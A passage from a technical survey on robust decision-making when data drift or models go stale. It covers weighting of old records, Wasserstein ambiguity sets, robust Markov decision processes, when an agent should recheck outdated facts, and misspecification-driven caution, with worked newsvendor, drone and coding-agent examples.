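is the average limit on the distance between the records' distributions and the next one. Shifting weight from the latest record to older ones makes the estimate less noisy but increases $D$.

The main theorem limits the chance that the next distribution $P$ lies outside the ambiguity set. If $\hat P_w$ is the distribution of the weighted records and $\varepsilon$ is the radius, a simplified form is

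$$\Pr\bigl[W(\hat P_w, P)\ge\varepsilon\bigr]\;\le\;\exp\bigl(-c\,N_{\text{eff}}\,(\varepsilon-D)^2\bigr),$$

as long as $\varepsilon$ exceeds $D$ by at least $C N_{\text{eff}}^{-q}$. The constants $c$ and $C$ depend on how widely outcomes can range and on how many quantities the planner tracks. The exponent $q$ is close to 1/2 for one quantity and about 1/10 for ten. In words, the radius first has to cover the drift. Only the remainder, $\varepsilon - D$, protects against sampling error, and it protects better when the effective sample is larger.

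The proof compares the planner's records with an imaginary set drawn entirely from the next period's distribution. Standard results limit how far the imaginary records are likely to be from that distribution. The real records differ from the imaginary ones by at most $D$ on average, so their expected distance from the distribution is at most $D$ larger. Replacing one real record changes this distance by at most that record's weight times the full range of outcomes, so if no record has much weight, the distance is unlikely to be far above its average.

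### How much weight each record deserves

For a given radius, the best weights are those that maximise $N_{\text{eff}}(\varepsilon-D)^2$. Moving a little weight from a heavily used record to an unused one increases the effective sample size, but it also adds drift if the unused record is older. Beyond some age, the added drift outweighs the gain even for the first sliver of weight, so the record gets none. Keehan and colleagues prove that some best set of weights always has the form

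$$w_k = (a_1 - a_2\,\theta_k)^+,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are constants. With a linear profile, the weights are proportional to $(\varepsilon/\rho - k)^+$, so they fall in a straight line and reach zero at the age where the drift could use up the whole radius.

Suppose the radius is three times the drift per period. The latest record gets 3 − 1 = 2 units of weight, the one before it gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the third gets 3 − 3 = 0. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The table compares these weights with simpler choices.

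| Weights, latest record first | $N_{\text{eff}}$ | $D$ | $N_{\text{eff}}(\varepsilon-D)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $\rho$ | $4\rho^2$ |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 2 | $1.5\rho$ | $4.5\rho^2$ |
| 2/3, 1/3 | 1.8 | $1.33\rho$ | $5\rho^2$ |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | $2\rho$ | $3\rho^2$ |

Averaging all three records is worse than using only the latest.

A larger radius allows the use of older records. When the radius is 30 times the drift per period, the best weights use 29 records. Two older methods can each reach about 89% of the best score at this radius. A window gives equal weight to the latest records and drops the rest, and it works best with 20 records. Exponential smoothing reduces the weight by a fixed fraction for each step back in time, and it works best with about 10% of the weight on the latest record. If the best weights limit the chance of failure to 5%, the window limits it to 7%.

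The planner may not know the shape of the drift profile. Changes that continue in one direction produce a linear profile, while a quantity that wanders up and down typically moves in proportion to the square root of time. Keehan and colleagues cover both with profiles of the form $\theta_k = k^\eta\rho$. As a rule of thumb, they recommend triangular weights, which fall linearly to zero whatever the profile, so the planner only has to choose the age at which they reach zero.

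With the best cut-off, triangular weights score at least 125/128 (about 98%) of the maximum, and never less than windowing or smoothing. This guarantee holds when $\eta p$ is between 1 and 2, where $p$ is the order of the Wasserstein distance. Order 1 averages the distances moved, while order 2 takes the square root of the average squared distance, so long moves count for more. In numerical checks, the score stayed above 95% of the maximum for $\eta p$ between 0.25 and 3.5. Losing 2% of the score raises a 5% limit on failure to only about 5.4%, so the exact shape of the weights matters little once the cut-off is right.

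### Why more records cannot remove the need for caution

Suppose demand has been exactly 100 copies every day for ten years and will be 103 tomorrow. Every weighting of the past data gives an estimate of 100, so any ambiguity set with a radius below 3 excludes tomorrow's true demand. Under drift, the radius has to cover at least the next change, which is not in the past data.

In practice, the radius must be larger still, because records are noisy and the planner needs to average several of them. Suppose daily demand has a standard deviation of 30 and the vendor averages the last $s$ days. Noise causes an error of about $30/\sqrt s$ in the average. If the mean has moved steadily in one direction, drift adds an error of $(s+1)/2$ times the daily change. The table shows the value of $s$ that minimizes the sum of these two errors.

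| Change in the mean per day | Best window | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 copy | 39 days | 4.8 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 1 copy | 10 days | 9.5 | 5.5 | 15.0 |
| 8 copies | 2 days | 21.2 | 12.0 | 33.2 |

When drift is eight times as fast, the best window is about a quarter as long and the error roughly doubles. This is because noise falls as $1/\sqrt s$ while drift grows as $\rho s$. The two balance when $s$ is proportional to $\rho^{-2/3}$, which makes the error proportional to $\rho^{1/3}$. Keehan and colleagues prove a limit on the necessary radius that scales the same way at moderate drift. At high drift, only the latest record is worth using, and the limit grows in proportion to $\rho$.

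Even slow drift matters under a cube-root law. Without drift, the vendor's average over two years of records would be off by about 1.1 copies. If the mean moves by an eighth of a copy a day, the average over the best window is off by 7.3 copies, and drift alone makes the average over the full two years off by about 46.

The situation is worse for a planner that tracks many quantities. With ten quantities and very slow drift, the limit on the radius scales as $\rho^{1/15}$, so cutting the drift to an eighth lowers the limit by only about 13%.

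### The same exponents in a different problem

In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) found the same exponents for an agent that learns as it goes and doesn't use ambiguity sets. In each of $T$ periods, the agent picks an action and gets a noisy signal about which direction would have been cheaper. For the vendor, knowing whether the stand sold out is enough. The costs change over time, and a variation budget $V$ limits the sum of the changes. Regret is the agent's total extra cost compared with someone who knew each period's expected costs in advance.

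Their agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm and restarts it at fixed intervals so that old lessons don't accumulate. If it restarts every $\Delta$ periods, learning adds about $\sqrt\Delta$ to regret in each interval, or $T/\sqrt\Delta$ in total, and changes within intervals add up to about $\Delta V$ more. The two terms balance at $\Delta = (T/V)^{2/3}$, giving regret of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With a steady drift of $\rho$ per period, $V = T\rho$, so the agent restarts every $\rho^{-2/3}$ periods and its regret is about $\rho^{1/3}$ per period. Keehan and colleagues point out that these exponents match their own.

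No algorithm can improve on this rate for general convex costs. In the proof, one of two similar cost functions is chosen at random at the start of each block of periods. The blocks are too short for the noisy signals to reliably reveal which one is in force before the next draw. The rate improves to $\sqrt{VT}$ if costs curve upwards strongly enough around the best action. But if the budget grows in proportion to time, because the world never stops changing, no policy can bring the average loss per period down to zero.

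### When the latest record is itself old

These results assume that the latest record is one period old. The drift profile can also account for a longer gap, such as when an agent last downloaded a price list six months ago. If the latest record is $g$ periods older than usual, a linear profile becomes $\theta_k = (g+k)\rho$. This adds $g\rho$ to $D$ and leaves the effective sample size unchanged. To keep the same protection, the planner adds $g\rho$ to the radius and keeps the same weights.

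Under steady drift, caution should grow in proportion to the time since the agent last looked. If the mean drifts by up to one copy a day, the vendor's radius must grow by 180 copies after 180 days. If the mean instead goes up or down by one copy at random each day, it will typically have moved by only about 13 copies. An agent should therefore consider whether changes accumulate, as inflation does, or partly cancel, because the protection it needs can differ greatly even when the data are equally old and the daily changes equally large. This growth over time is also a reason for some planners to be more cautious about the later steps of a plan.

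### Unknown drift

An agent rarely knows $\rho$, but the best weights depend only on the ratio of the radius to the drift, and moderate mistakes are tolerable. In the vendor example with a drift of one copy a day, the best window gives an error of 15.0. A vendor who underestimates the drift by a factor of eight uses 39 days of records and has an error of 24.8, about 65% larger than the best window's. Overestimating the drift by the same factor leads the vendor to use only two days of records, which gives an error of 22.7, about 50% larger.

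A wrong guess about how much the environment will vary can do more damage over a long run. Besbes and colleagues give an example in which the agent assumes a fixed variation budget, but the true variation over $T$ periods grows as $T^{1/4}$. The regret guarantee worsens from order $T^{3/4}$ to order $T^{11/12}$. Over 10,000 periods, ignoring constants, the bound is about 4,600 instead of 1,000. They left open whether an agent could do nearly as well without knowing the budget.

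Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, solved a closely related problem, in which the agent estimates the current distribution from past samples. They note that estimating the drift itself is "often impossible" with one sample per period, so their algorithm chooses how many recent samples to use without estimating the drift. It starts with the latest sample and keeps doubling the window as long as the difference between the latest $r$ samples and the latest $2r$ is small enough for noise to explain. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the guarantee for the best window. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, extends the approach to estimating the probability of each outcome when the agent has no complete list of outcomes in advance.

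Suppose the vendor stops adding older days when two averages differ by more than three standard errors. If the rival stand closed eight days ago, raising mean demand from 100 to 160, the last eight days average about 160 and the last sixteen about 130. That difference is four standard errors, so the vendor uses only the last eight days. If the rival closed two days ago, the difference between the last two days and the last four is only two standard errors, so the vendor probably keeps mixing old and new demand. The published algorithm uses wider thresholds, so it would need a larger or longer-lasting change before it stopped.

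The vendor also may not see all of the demand, because a stand that orders 138 copies can sell at most 138. When mean demand rises from 100 to 160, average sales rise only from about 99 to 134, so little more than half of the change appears in the sales records. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) studies newsvendors that have to detect changes from sales alone, as well as ones that see the full demand. An and colleagues also give a newsvendor algorithm that doesn't need to know how much demand varies over time. It achieves the same regret bound as their fixed window, which does need to know this.

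All of these methods need a steady supply of new observations. An agent with a single saved price list has nothing to compare it with, so it has to get its drift limit from other data, such as the history of similar prices. Even an agent with perfect records of past drift has to assume that the next change will resemble earlier ones.

### Does the method lower costs?

Keehan and colleagues tested their method on simulated newsvendors that stock between one and ten items. Each missed sale costs between 3 and 9, and each unsold unit costs 1. In each period, 1,000 customers buy at most one item each, and the purchase probabilities wander at random. Occasionally demand comes from a second, more unusual set of probabilities, which also wander at random.

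Each of the 3,000 simulations had 100 past periods. The vendor used orders in the last 30 of those periods to choose its settings, and was then scored on one more order. The robust method therefore takes the form of its weights from the theory, but its radius from past performance. The theoretical radius would be far too large. For demand between 0 and 1,000, with 100 equally weighted records and no drift, the simplified bound requires a radius of at least 245 units for 95% confidence.

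The simulation used the Wasserstein distance of order 2, so the vendor's order quantity depends on both the weights and the radius. For instance, if every record shows a demand of 100 and shortages cost nine times as much as surpluses, a radius of 15 raises the order quantity from 100 to 120. With a distance of order 1, the quantity would depend only on the weights.

When drift was small, plain averaging of all the data had the lowest cost. The robust method did slightly worse because it didn't always choose the settings that reproduce plain averaging. As drift increased, plain averaging did badly and the robust method overtook exponential smoothing. With ten items, the robust method's cost was about 11% below that of smoothing when each item's purchase probability could move by up to 5 percentage points per period, and about 15% below when it could move by up to 10. Triangular weights did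 about as well as the theoretically best ones.

Another robust method did worse throughout. It draws a ball around each record, larger for older records, and guards against the distributions that lie in all of the balls. Every ball has to allow for the noise in a single observation, so the overlap can't shrink to a point, even if the world never changes.

Those are substantial savings, but the simulated world suits the method. Drift continues at the same rate after the vendor chooses its settings, so the last 30 periods are a good guide to the next one. If a market were calm for 100 periods and then changed, the vendor would probably have chosen little protection. The advantage with ten items is also partly due to faster overall change, because each item's probability moves separately.

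Smoothing already favours recent data, so most of the savings over smoothing probably come from robustness. Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, separated the two effects. They trained neural networks to trade a stock to offset the risk of an option the trader had sold. The networks learned from simulated price paths while the stock's average growth and volatility gradually changed, and were then tested on later paths, after these had changed further. The robust version trained against an adversary that could make bad paths more likely and distort the paths themselves.

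| Training | Average loss in the worst cases | Average loss overall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.99 | 4.53 |
| More weight on recent paths | 8.71 | 4.53 |
| Robust, equal weights | 7.27 | 4.57 |
| Robust, more weight on recent paths | 7.22 | 4.58 |

Weighting reduced the worst-case loss by 3%, and robustness reduced it by 19%. Adding weighting to robustness changed the worst-case loss by less than the variation between training runs. Robustness increased the average loss by about 1%.

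The results were weaker in price models fitted to five real stocks, using 2008–2019 data for training and 2024–2025 data for testing. Robust training with equal weights lowered the risk in six of ten comparisons and made no difference in three. Prices fell more severely in the training years than in the test years, so the experiment also tested whether caution would be excessive in a calmer market. Schneider and colleagues chose the amount of protection by its performance on validation data. They suggest estimating the drift limit from rolling comparisons of past data or with change-point detection, and leave continual updating to future work.

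### Dependent records and sudden breaks

The theorem also assumes that records are independent once their distributions are fixed, but real records often aren't. A week of rain lowers demand on seven days, and those days contain less information than seven separate rainy days would. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5 and halves with each additional day, 30 days are only about as informative as ten independent ones. The effective sample size doesn't account for this, so the planner will be overconfident. An agent that has saved ten web pages may have the same problem if all ten were copied from one original.

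*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the ambiguity set by how much a change in distribution could alter the loss from the available decisions. Its guarantees extend to Markovian data, where each observation depends on the one before. The set's radius also shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ records, even when there are many quantities to track. Keehan and colleagues leave both extensions to future work.

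A sudden break is harder to fit into a linear profile. When the rival stand closed, mean demand rose by 60 overnight. Covering that jump would require $\rho = 60$, and the vendor would then discard nearly all of its records every day in case a break had just happened. A flat profile describes the risk better because, if the break may come tomorrow, every past record is equally far from tomorrow's distribution. The best weights are then equal, and the radius has to exceed 60. An agent that may face a future break should keep its old data and increase its protection. Once the break has happened, the agent should drop the data from before it, for example with the doubling window.

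The variation budget in Besbes and colleagues' model allows sudden jumps, as long as they are rare or small enough for the total change to stay within the budget. But the model's guarantee covers the total loss over many periods, so a single jump can still cause a large loss when it happens.

Finally, Keehan and colleagues' planner makes only one decision. A vendor that orders again tomorrow can correct a mistake, so it may need less protection today. It can also learn more about demand by stocking 170 copies instead of 138, because selling out hides how many more people wanted one. That information may be worth the cost of some unsold papers.

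## Theory: worst-case planning over many steps

A robust Markov decision process extends worst-case planning to a sequence of decisions. It has the states, actions, rewards and discount factor $\gamma$ of an ordinary Markov decision process, but the planner knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an uncertainty set. The planner looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward under the worst probabilities in the set.

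Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) developed the form that most later work builds on, in which each state $s$ and action $a$ have their own set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ of possible probabilities for the next state. The value of a state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

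The only difference from the ordinary equation is the minimum. The agent picks an action, an imagined opponent picks the worst probabilities the set allows for that action, and chance then determines the next state.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge or take a ring road. According to its traffic data, the bridge has a 90% chance of leading straight to the customer, a state worth 100, and a 10% chance of ending in a jam, a state worth 40. Without discounting, the bridge is worth 94 on average. The ring road is worth 88 for certain. But the data are old, and the chance of a jam could now be as high as 30%. At 30%, the bridge is worth only 82 on average, so the robust plan is to take the ring road.

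To solve the equation, a planner starts with any guess at the values, uses the right-hand side to update every state's value, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 passes reduce that error to less than 1% of its original size.

### Why the worst case has to split up

This method works only if the opponent's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. This assumption is called rectangularity because the whole set is then a product of smaller sets, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. The equation above uses the state-action version, in which the opponent chooses separately for every state and action. In the state version, the opponent chooses for all the actions in a state at once, before the agent picks one, and the set can rule out some combinations of these choices.

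Suppose two roads lead to a customer and exactly one is closed, but the agent doesn't know which. The state-action version can't express the "exactly one" condition, so whichever road the agent takes might be closed, and its guaranteed chance of arriving is zero. In the state version, the opponent has to close one road before the agent chooses, so an agent that tosses a coin gets through half the time, whichever road is closed.

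The best kind of policy therefore depends on the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an introduction to the field, gives the main results for closed sets. With state-action sets, at least one best policy always takes the same action in the same state. With state sets, the agent may have to randomise, but it can ignore the past as long as the set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. With general sets, the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far.

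General sets are also hard to compute with. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) reports that Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that finding the worst case is NP-hard even for a fixed policy. A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

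Grand-Clément presents a proof that computing the worst case can be NP-hard. In the proof, an agent moves between towns along one-way roads and earns a reward whenever it is in its home town. The agent has no decisions to make. The opponent chooses the probability of each move, but the probabilities of moving into any town must add up to one, just like those of moving out of it. The opponent wants to keep the agent away from home for as long as possible, and the best it could do is a tour that visits every other town exactly once before returning. A method for computing the worst case would therefore also determine whether such a tour exists, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem and is known to be NP-hard.

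Rectangularity removes this difficulty by letting the opponent choose the probabilities in each state independently of the others, just as a policy can choose its actions. Finding the worst case for a fixed policy then means solving an ordinary Markov decision process with the rewards negated, which the usual methods can do.

The state version used to be much slower to solve than the state-action version, because each update has to consider all the actions in a state together. Ho and colleagues break that update into simpler problems for sets of possible models in which each state has a total amount of change to share among its actions. Their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving the ordinary problem. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to choose the state-action version, which is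 more pessimistic.

Planners can't relax the rectangularity assumption much further and still use the robust Bellman equation. Grand-Clément shows that if a closed convex set isn't rectangular by state, the equation gives the wrong value for some choice of rewards, discount factor and starting point.

### What separate worst cases cost

A drone has to fly 10 km out and 10 km back at 30 km/h, with a battery that lasts 45 minutes. In still air the trip takes 40 minutes. The forecast is a day old, and there may now be a wind of up to 6 km/h along the route in either direction. A steady 6 km/h wind lengthens one leg to 25 minutes and shortens the other to about 17, for a total of 42 minutes. A rectangular set lets the wind on each leg vary independently, so it includes a headwind both ways. That trip would take 50 minutes, so the robust plan is to stay on the ground.

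Linking the legs helps here because the same wind is bad for one and good for the other. It wouldn't help if the unknown were a worn motor, which slows both. Grand-Clément describes a similar result for sets where a few shared factors drive all the transitions. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the worst setting of each factor is the same from every state. The opponent then gains nothing from choosing separately, and the state-action method gives the right answer.

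Worst-case assumptions made separately for each step also compound over a long plan. If a coding agent's plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability 0.99, the plan succeeds 82% of the time. A software update may since have reduced that probability to 0.94 for some of the steps. If the planner assumes the lower probability for every step, the plan's estimated chance of success falls to 29%. For 50 steps, the two figures are 61% and 5%.

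This can change what the agent does. Suppose each step can also be done by a slower method that works 98% of the time and that the update can't have affected. Against an opponent that may lower every step's success rate, the robust plan uses the slower method throughout and succeeds 67% of the time. If nothing has changed, that is 15 percentage points worse than the ordinary method. The robust plan is better only if at least four of the 20 steps have deteriorated. If each step has an independent 5% chance of having deteriorated, the probability of four or more is about 1.6%.

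Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) make the same objection to rectangular sets in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*. A planner that uses these sets assumes that everything takes its worst value at once, which rarely happens in practice. But as with the year-old price list, the errors may have a common cause, such as a faulty new version of a library that all 20 steps call. The slower method is worth using if the chance of such a common failure exceeds about 28%.

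### Limiting the number of surprises

Mannor and colleagues keep the separate sets but limit how many times the probabilities can depart from the nominal ones, much as a budget of uncertainty does in a single decision. If the chance of success can fall to 0.94 in at most two of the 20 steps, the ordinary method succeeds at least 74% of the time. Over 50 steps it succeeds at least 55% of the time, compared with 61% under the nominal model. Two deviations reduce the plan's chance of success by about a tenth, however long the plan is.

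The planner still has to choose the limit. If steps deviate independently and the expected number of deviations is $m$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the actual number is no more than

$$D=m+\tfrac13\log\tfrac1\delta\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\,m}{\log(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

For 20 steps with a 5% chance each, $m$ is 1, and 95% confidence gives a $D$ of 4.6, so the planner should allow for four deviations. Three would be enough if it used the exact probabilities. The extra deviation changes which method does better, because the ordinary method succeeds 70% of the time with three deviations but only 66% with four, just below the slower method.

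How hard the plan is to compute depends on when the opponent has to decide. If it must choose in advance which states will deviate, and the agent never finds out, the problem is NP-hard even when each state's set is just a line between two points. It becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. It is also tractable if the opponent decides as it goes along and the agent sees each deviation after it happens. In this last case, the planner only has to keep track of one extra number, the number $d$ of deviations still available:

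$$V_t(s,d)=\max_a\ \min\Bigl\{Q_t(s,a,\hat p,d),\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_s}Q_t(s,a,p,d-1)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\hat p$ denotes the nominal probabilities, and $Q_t$ is the reward for the step plus the expected value of the later steps. The opponent can leave the probabilities alone and keep its $d$ deviations, or change them and have $d-1$ left. The planner works backward from the last step to the first.

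By this calculation, an agent with a 20-step plan and a limit of two deviations should use the ordinary method until ten steps remain, then switch to the slower one. If one deviation has already happened, it should wait until five steps remain to switch. After two, it never needs the slower method. Slowing down to guard against deviations adds less time near the end, when few steps remain, than at the start.

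This rule guarantees a 74% chance of success, the same as using the ordinary method throughout. But if nothing has changed, the rule still succeeds only 74% of the time, while the ordinary method succeeds 82%. The calculation still leads to switching because it is based only on the worst future from the current step, and after ten smooth steps the opponent has both deviations left.

So this agent becomes more careful when steps go smoothly and less careful after surprises, which makes sense if the number of surprises really is limited. An agent with a stale model should usually do the opposite, since one step that no longer works suggests that others may not work either.

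The agent must also be able to recognise a deviation. Mannor and colleagues' examples, a storm on a helicopter's route and a market crash, are easy to see. Grand-Clément asks how an agent that observes only the sequence of states could know that the probabilities behind it had changed. In the 20-step plan, a step that succeeds looks the same whether its chance of success was 0.99 or 0.94. The method therefore suits visible, one-off events such as a bridge closure better than a gradual loss of reliability.

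### A world that changed once and a world that keeps changing

Suppose the agent has ten deliveries to make, one a day, and two possible roads, exactly one of which is closed each day. How many deliveries it can guarantee depends on when the opponent chooses which road to close.

| When the opponent chooses | Best plan | Expected deliveries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Each day, after seeing which road the agent takes | None helps | 0 |
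| Each day, before the agent chooses | Toss a coin every day | 5 |
| Once, before the first day | Toss a coin on the first day, then use the open road | 9.5 |

The table adapts an example from Grand-Clément. If the same road stays closed, the agent can learn which one it is from one trip and use that knowledge on the other nine days. If the closure can move every day, the agent can't use yesterday's trip to predict which road is closed today.

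An opponent that chooses once suits an outdated model of a world that has stopped changing. The model's errors stay the same over time, so the agent can learn from its own steps. If the world is still changing, an opponent that can choose again at every step fits better.

The standard method gives the same plan for both. Grand-Clément shows that if a set is closed, convex and rectangular, a fixed opponent can do as much harm as one that changes the model at every step, and a policy that ignores the past is best against either. Learning helped in the two-road example because the set contained only two possibilities and so wasn't convex. If each road could also be closed at random on half the days, a fixed opponent would choose that, and the agent could expect only five deliveries. An agent that solves the robust Bellman equation for a stale model therefore plans as if it will learn nothing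 useful along the way.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) studies an agent that learns while seeking a high average reward over an unlimited time. An opponent picks the true model at the start and can't change it later, and the set of possible models need not be rectangular. Wang and Si compare the agent's reward with that of an agent that knows the true model. If the total shortfall grows more slowly than time whichever model is true, the learning agent's policy is also the best possible in the worst case, so an agent that learns this well doesn't need to compute a worst case.

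This requires that no mistake is permanent. Roughly, the agent must always be able to get back to any state that matters in the long run. Wang and Si give an example without this property, where every policy keeps losing reward at a constant rate.

A long-run average also doesn't show the total reward lost while learning, which can be high at the start and typically keeps growing, for instance with the square root of time. Wang and Si reduce this loss with an agent that begins with the best policy for the worst model in the set and checks as it goes whether its observations fit that model. If they don't, it switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage. Later stages are longer, and false alarms become rarer. As a result, the agent's total reward never falls more than a fixed amount below what it would have earned at the worst-case average, however long it runs.

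An agent that will work for months in a changed world could follow the same pattern, starting cautiously and relaxing once evidence shows that conditions are better than the worst case. The result is of little use to the coding agent, whose plan fails if any step fails.

Under continuing drift, an opponent that can pick any model in the set at every step is usually too strong. If the model was right when the plan began and the world changes slowly, early steps need less protection than late ones. Suppose the lowest possible success probability in the 20-step plan falls by a quarter of a percentage point with each step, reaching 0.94 at the last. The plan's worst-case chance of success is then 48%, instead of the 29% that results from assuming 0.94 at every step. Risk-Averse Tree Search, a planner for changing environments, also limits how far the model can move over the course of the plan.

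When the agent can measure what is drifting, it can add the measurement to the state. Suppose the drone can measure the wind, and the wind can change by at most 1 km/h between the outward leg and the return. Each state can then have its own set of possible next winds, so the uncertainty set is rectangular again, but it no longer allows a full headwind both ways. The longest possible trip is just over 42 minutes, so the drone can fly.

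## Theory: when to check the model, ask for help or hold back

A hedged plan does slightly worse than an unhedged one on each day that the old model is still right. An agent can sometimes avoid this loss by checking whether the model is still right. Suppose the newspaper vendor thinks there is a 10% chance that mean demand has risen from 100 to 160. The best single order is then about 151 copies, with an expected cost of 67 a day. A vendor who knows the mean orders either 138 or 198 copies, with an expected cost of 53 a day either way, so finding out the mean is worth up to 14 a day. An agent that already hedges has less to gain from checking than one that doesn't. For a vendor who otherwise kept ordering 138 copies, finding out would be worth 18 a day.

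### When a fact is too old to use unchecked

Suppose changes to a fact arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a day. The chance that a record of age $t$ is stale is then

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Say an agent has a five-day-old freight quote, and such quotes change about once every ten days. At that rate of 0.1 changes a day, the quote has a 39% chance of being stale. If acting on a stale quote costs 10, the expected loss is 3.9. Asking for a new quote costs 2, so the agent should ask. With these costs, asking is worthwhile once the quote is more than about 2.2 days old.

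The argument makes three assumptions, each of which can be false: the agent knows the rate, the check returns the current value, and knowing the value prevents the loss.

The agent needs only a rough estimate of the rate. For a five-day-old quote, checking is worthwhile at any rate above about 0.045 a day, or one change every 22 days. But a short history can be misleading. If a quote changes at a rate of 0.1 a day, it has a 5% chance of staying the same for 30 days. Some changes follow a calendar. If a supplier reissues its prices on the first of each month, a list from the 31st is out of date a day later, while a list from the 2nd is good for weeks. The agent must also keep track of how old its records are, which language-model agents don't do by default.

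A check can also return old information. If the freight company's website shows quotes from three days ago, there is a 26% chance that the quote the agent gets is stale. The expected loss is then 2.6, plus 2 for the check, which is worse than not checking. A slow reply can also be out of date if the value changes before the agent acts. If the agent has already signed a contract and could avoid only half the loss, the check isn't worth making, because it saves slightly less than 2 on average.

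An agent that relies on the same fact continuously needs a schedule. Suppose each check costs $k$, a stale value costs $\ell$ a day until the next check, and the agent checks every $\tau$ days. If changes are rare between checks, one happens with probability of about $\lambda\tau$ and goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The total cost per day is then about

$$\frac{k}{\tau}+\frac{\lambda\,\ell\,\tau}{2},$$

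which is lowest at $\tau=\sqrt{2k/(\lambda\ell)}$. With a checking cost of 2, a loss of 10 a day and a rate of 0.1, the agent should check every two days. If changes come four times as often, it should check twice as often.

Checking is especially valuable when many facts change together. If twenty prices come from one list that the supplier always reissues as a whole, the date on the list shows whether all twenty are current. If each price changes independently, checking one reveals nothing about the other nineteen.

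### Caution that depends on the evidence

An agent can notice when its predictions keep failing, even though it can't look up every error in its model. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes an agent that becomes more cautious the worse its models fit what it has seen.

The agent has a set of models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, but it also suspects that all of them are wrong. If model $i$ has probability $\mu_i$ and predicts outcomes with distribution $q_i$, the agent scores an action by

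$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\min_{p}\Bigl\{\mathbb E_p[\text{reward}]+\frac{1}{\kappa}\,D(p\,\|\,q_i)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\kappa$ is the agent's concern that its models are wrong. It works like $\delta$ in Gotoh and colleagues' portfolios, so a larger value means more caution. When $\kappa$ is very large, the agent judges each action by the worst outcome that its models consider possible. Gotoh and colleagues chose $\delta$ by resampling old records, but Lanzani's agent sets $\kappa$ by

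$$\kappa_t=\frac{1}{c\,t}\,\log\frac{\text{likelihood of the data under the best alternative}}{\text{likelihood under the best of the agent's models}},$$

where $t$ is the number of observations and $c$ is a constant. The alternatives are a broader set of distributions with less structure than the agent's own models.

For example, suppose the vendor's only model is that demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, and the alternatives allow any mean. The logarithm divided by $t$ is 0.056 if demand has averaged 110 and 2 if it has averaged 160, so the vendor's concern is 36 times as high in the second case.

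Lanzani proves that with a suitable $c$, an agent following this rule earns a long-run average reward at least nearly as high as the best that any single action could guarantee, and that if one of its models is almost right, it loses almost no reward by being cautious, apart from mistakes that an agent with a correct model could also get stuck in. An ordinary Bayesian agent lacks the first guarantee in many decision problems, while an agent that always prepares for the worst of its models can lose reward even when one of them is right. Rules that raise concern systematically faster or slower than this one also fail in some problems.

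An agent that blames too many failed predictions on chance may end up treating its best-fitting model as true even though it is wrong. One that expects even short records to match its models closely may end up preparing for the worst possible outcome. Lanzani's preferred rule avoids both extremes, but an agent that follows it may never settle on one policy. In one application, a central bank follows a conservative policy whose results its models explain well. It becomes less concerned that the models are wrong and switches to an aggressive policy, which makes inflation more variable than they predict. Its concern then rises, and it returns to the conservative policy.

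A delivery robot could fall into the same cycle. While it takes the ring road, its predictions come true and it becomes less cautious. It then tries the bridge again, even though its success on the ring road is no evidence about the bridge.

Concern that the model is wrong usually pushes the agent towards actions with less variable results, which may or may not be better. Suppose a worker can earn 1 and pay 25% tax, keeping 0.75, or earn 2 and pay 50% tax on all of it, which leaves 0.6 after subtracting 0.4 for the extra effort. Earning 1 is better. But a worker who now earns 2 and thinks everyone pays 50% expects to keep only 0.5 by earning 1, so they keep earning 2. Doubting this simple tax model corrects the mistake, because it favours the lower income, which exposes less money to an uncertain rate. In another of Lanzani's examples, buyers bid too little because they don't realise that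 sellers ask more for better goods. Caution makes them bid even less, and they may leave the market.

The method also reacts slowly to recent changes in the world. In a draft of the paper, Lanzani (2023) notes that the amount of misspecification is assumed to be constant over time, which makes it possible to learn. Suppose the vendor has two years of records with a mean of 100, followed by ten days with a mean of 160. Averaged over the full history, the misfit is more than 5,000 times smaller than over the last ten days alone. An agent in a changing world should therefore measure the misfit over a recent window, although the theorems don't cover that version.

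### Asking a mentor

An agent may not find out that its model is wrong until it has made a first, irreversible mistake. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that plans for the worst case and sometimes lets a mentor choose its action. The mentor can be a person or another policy that the designers trust.

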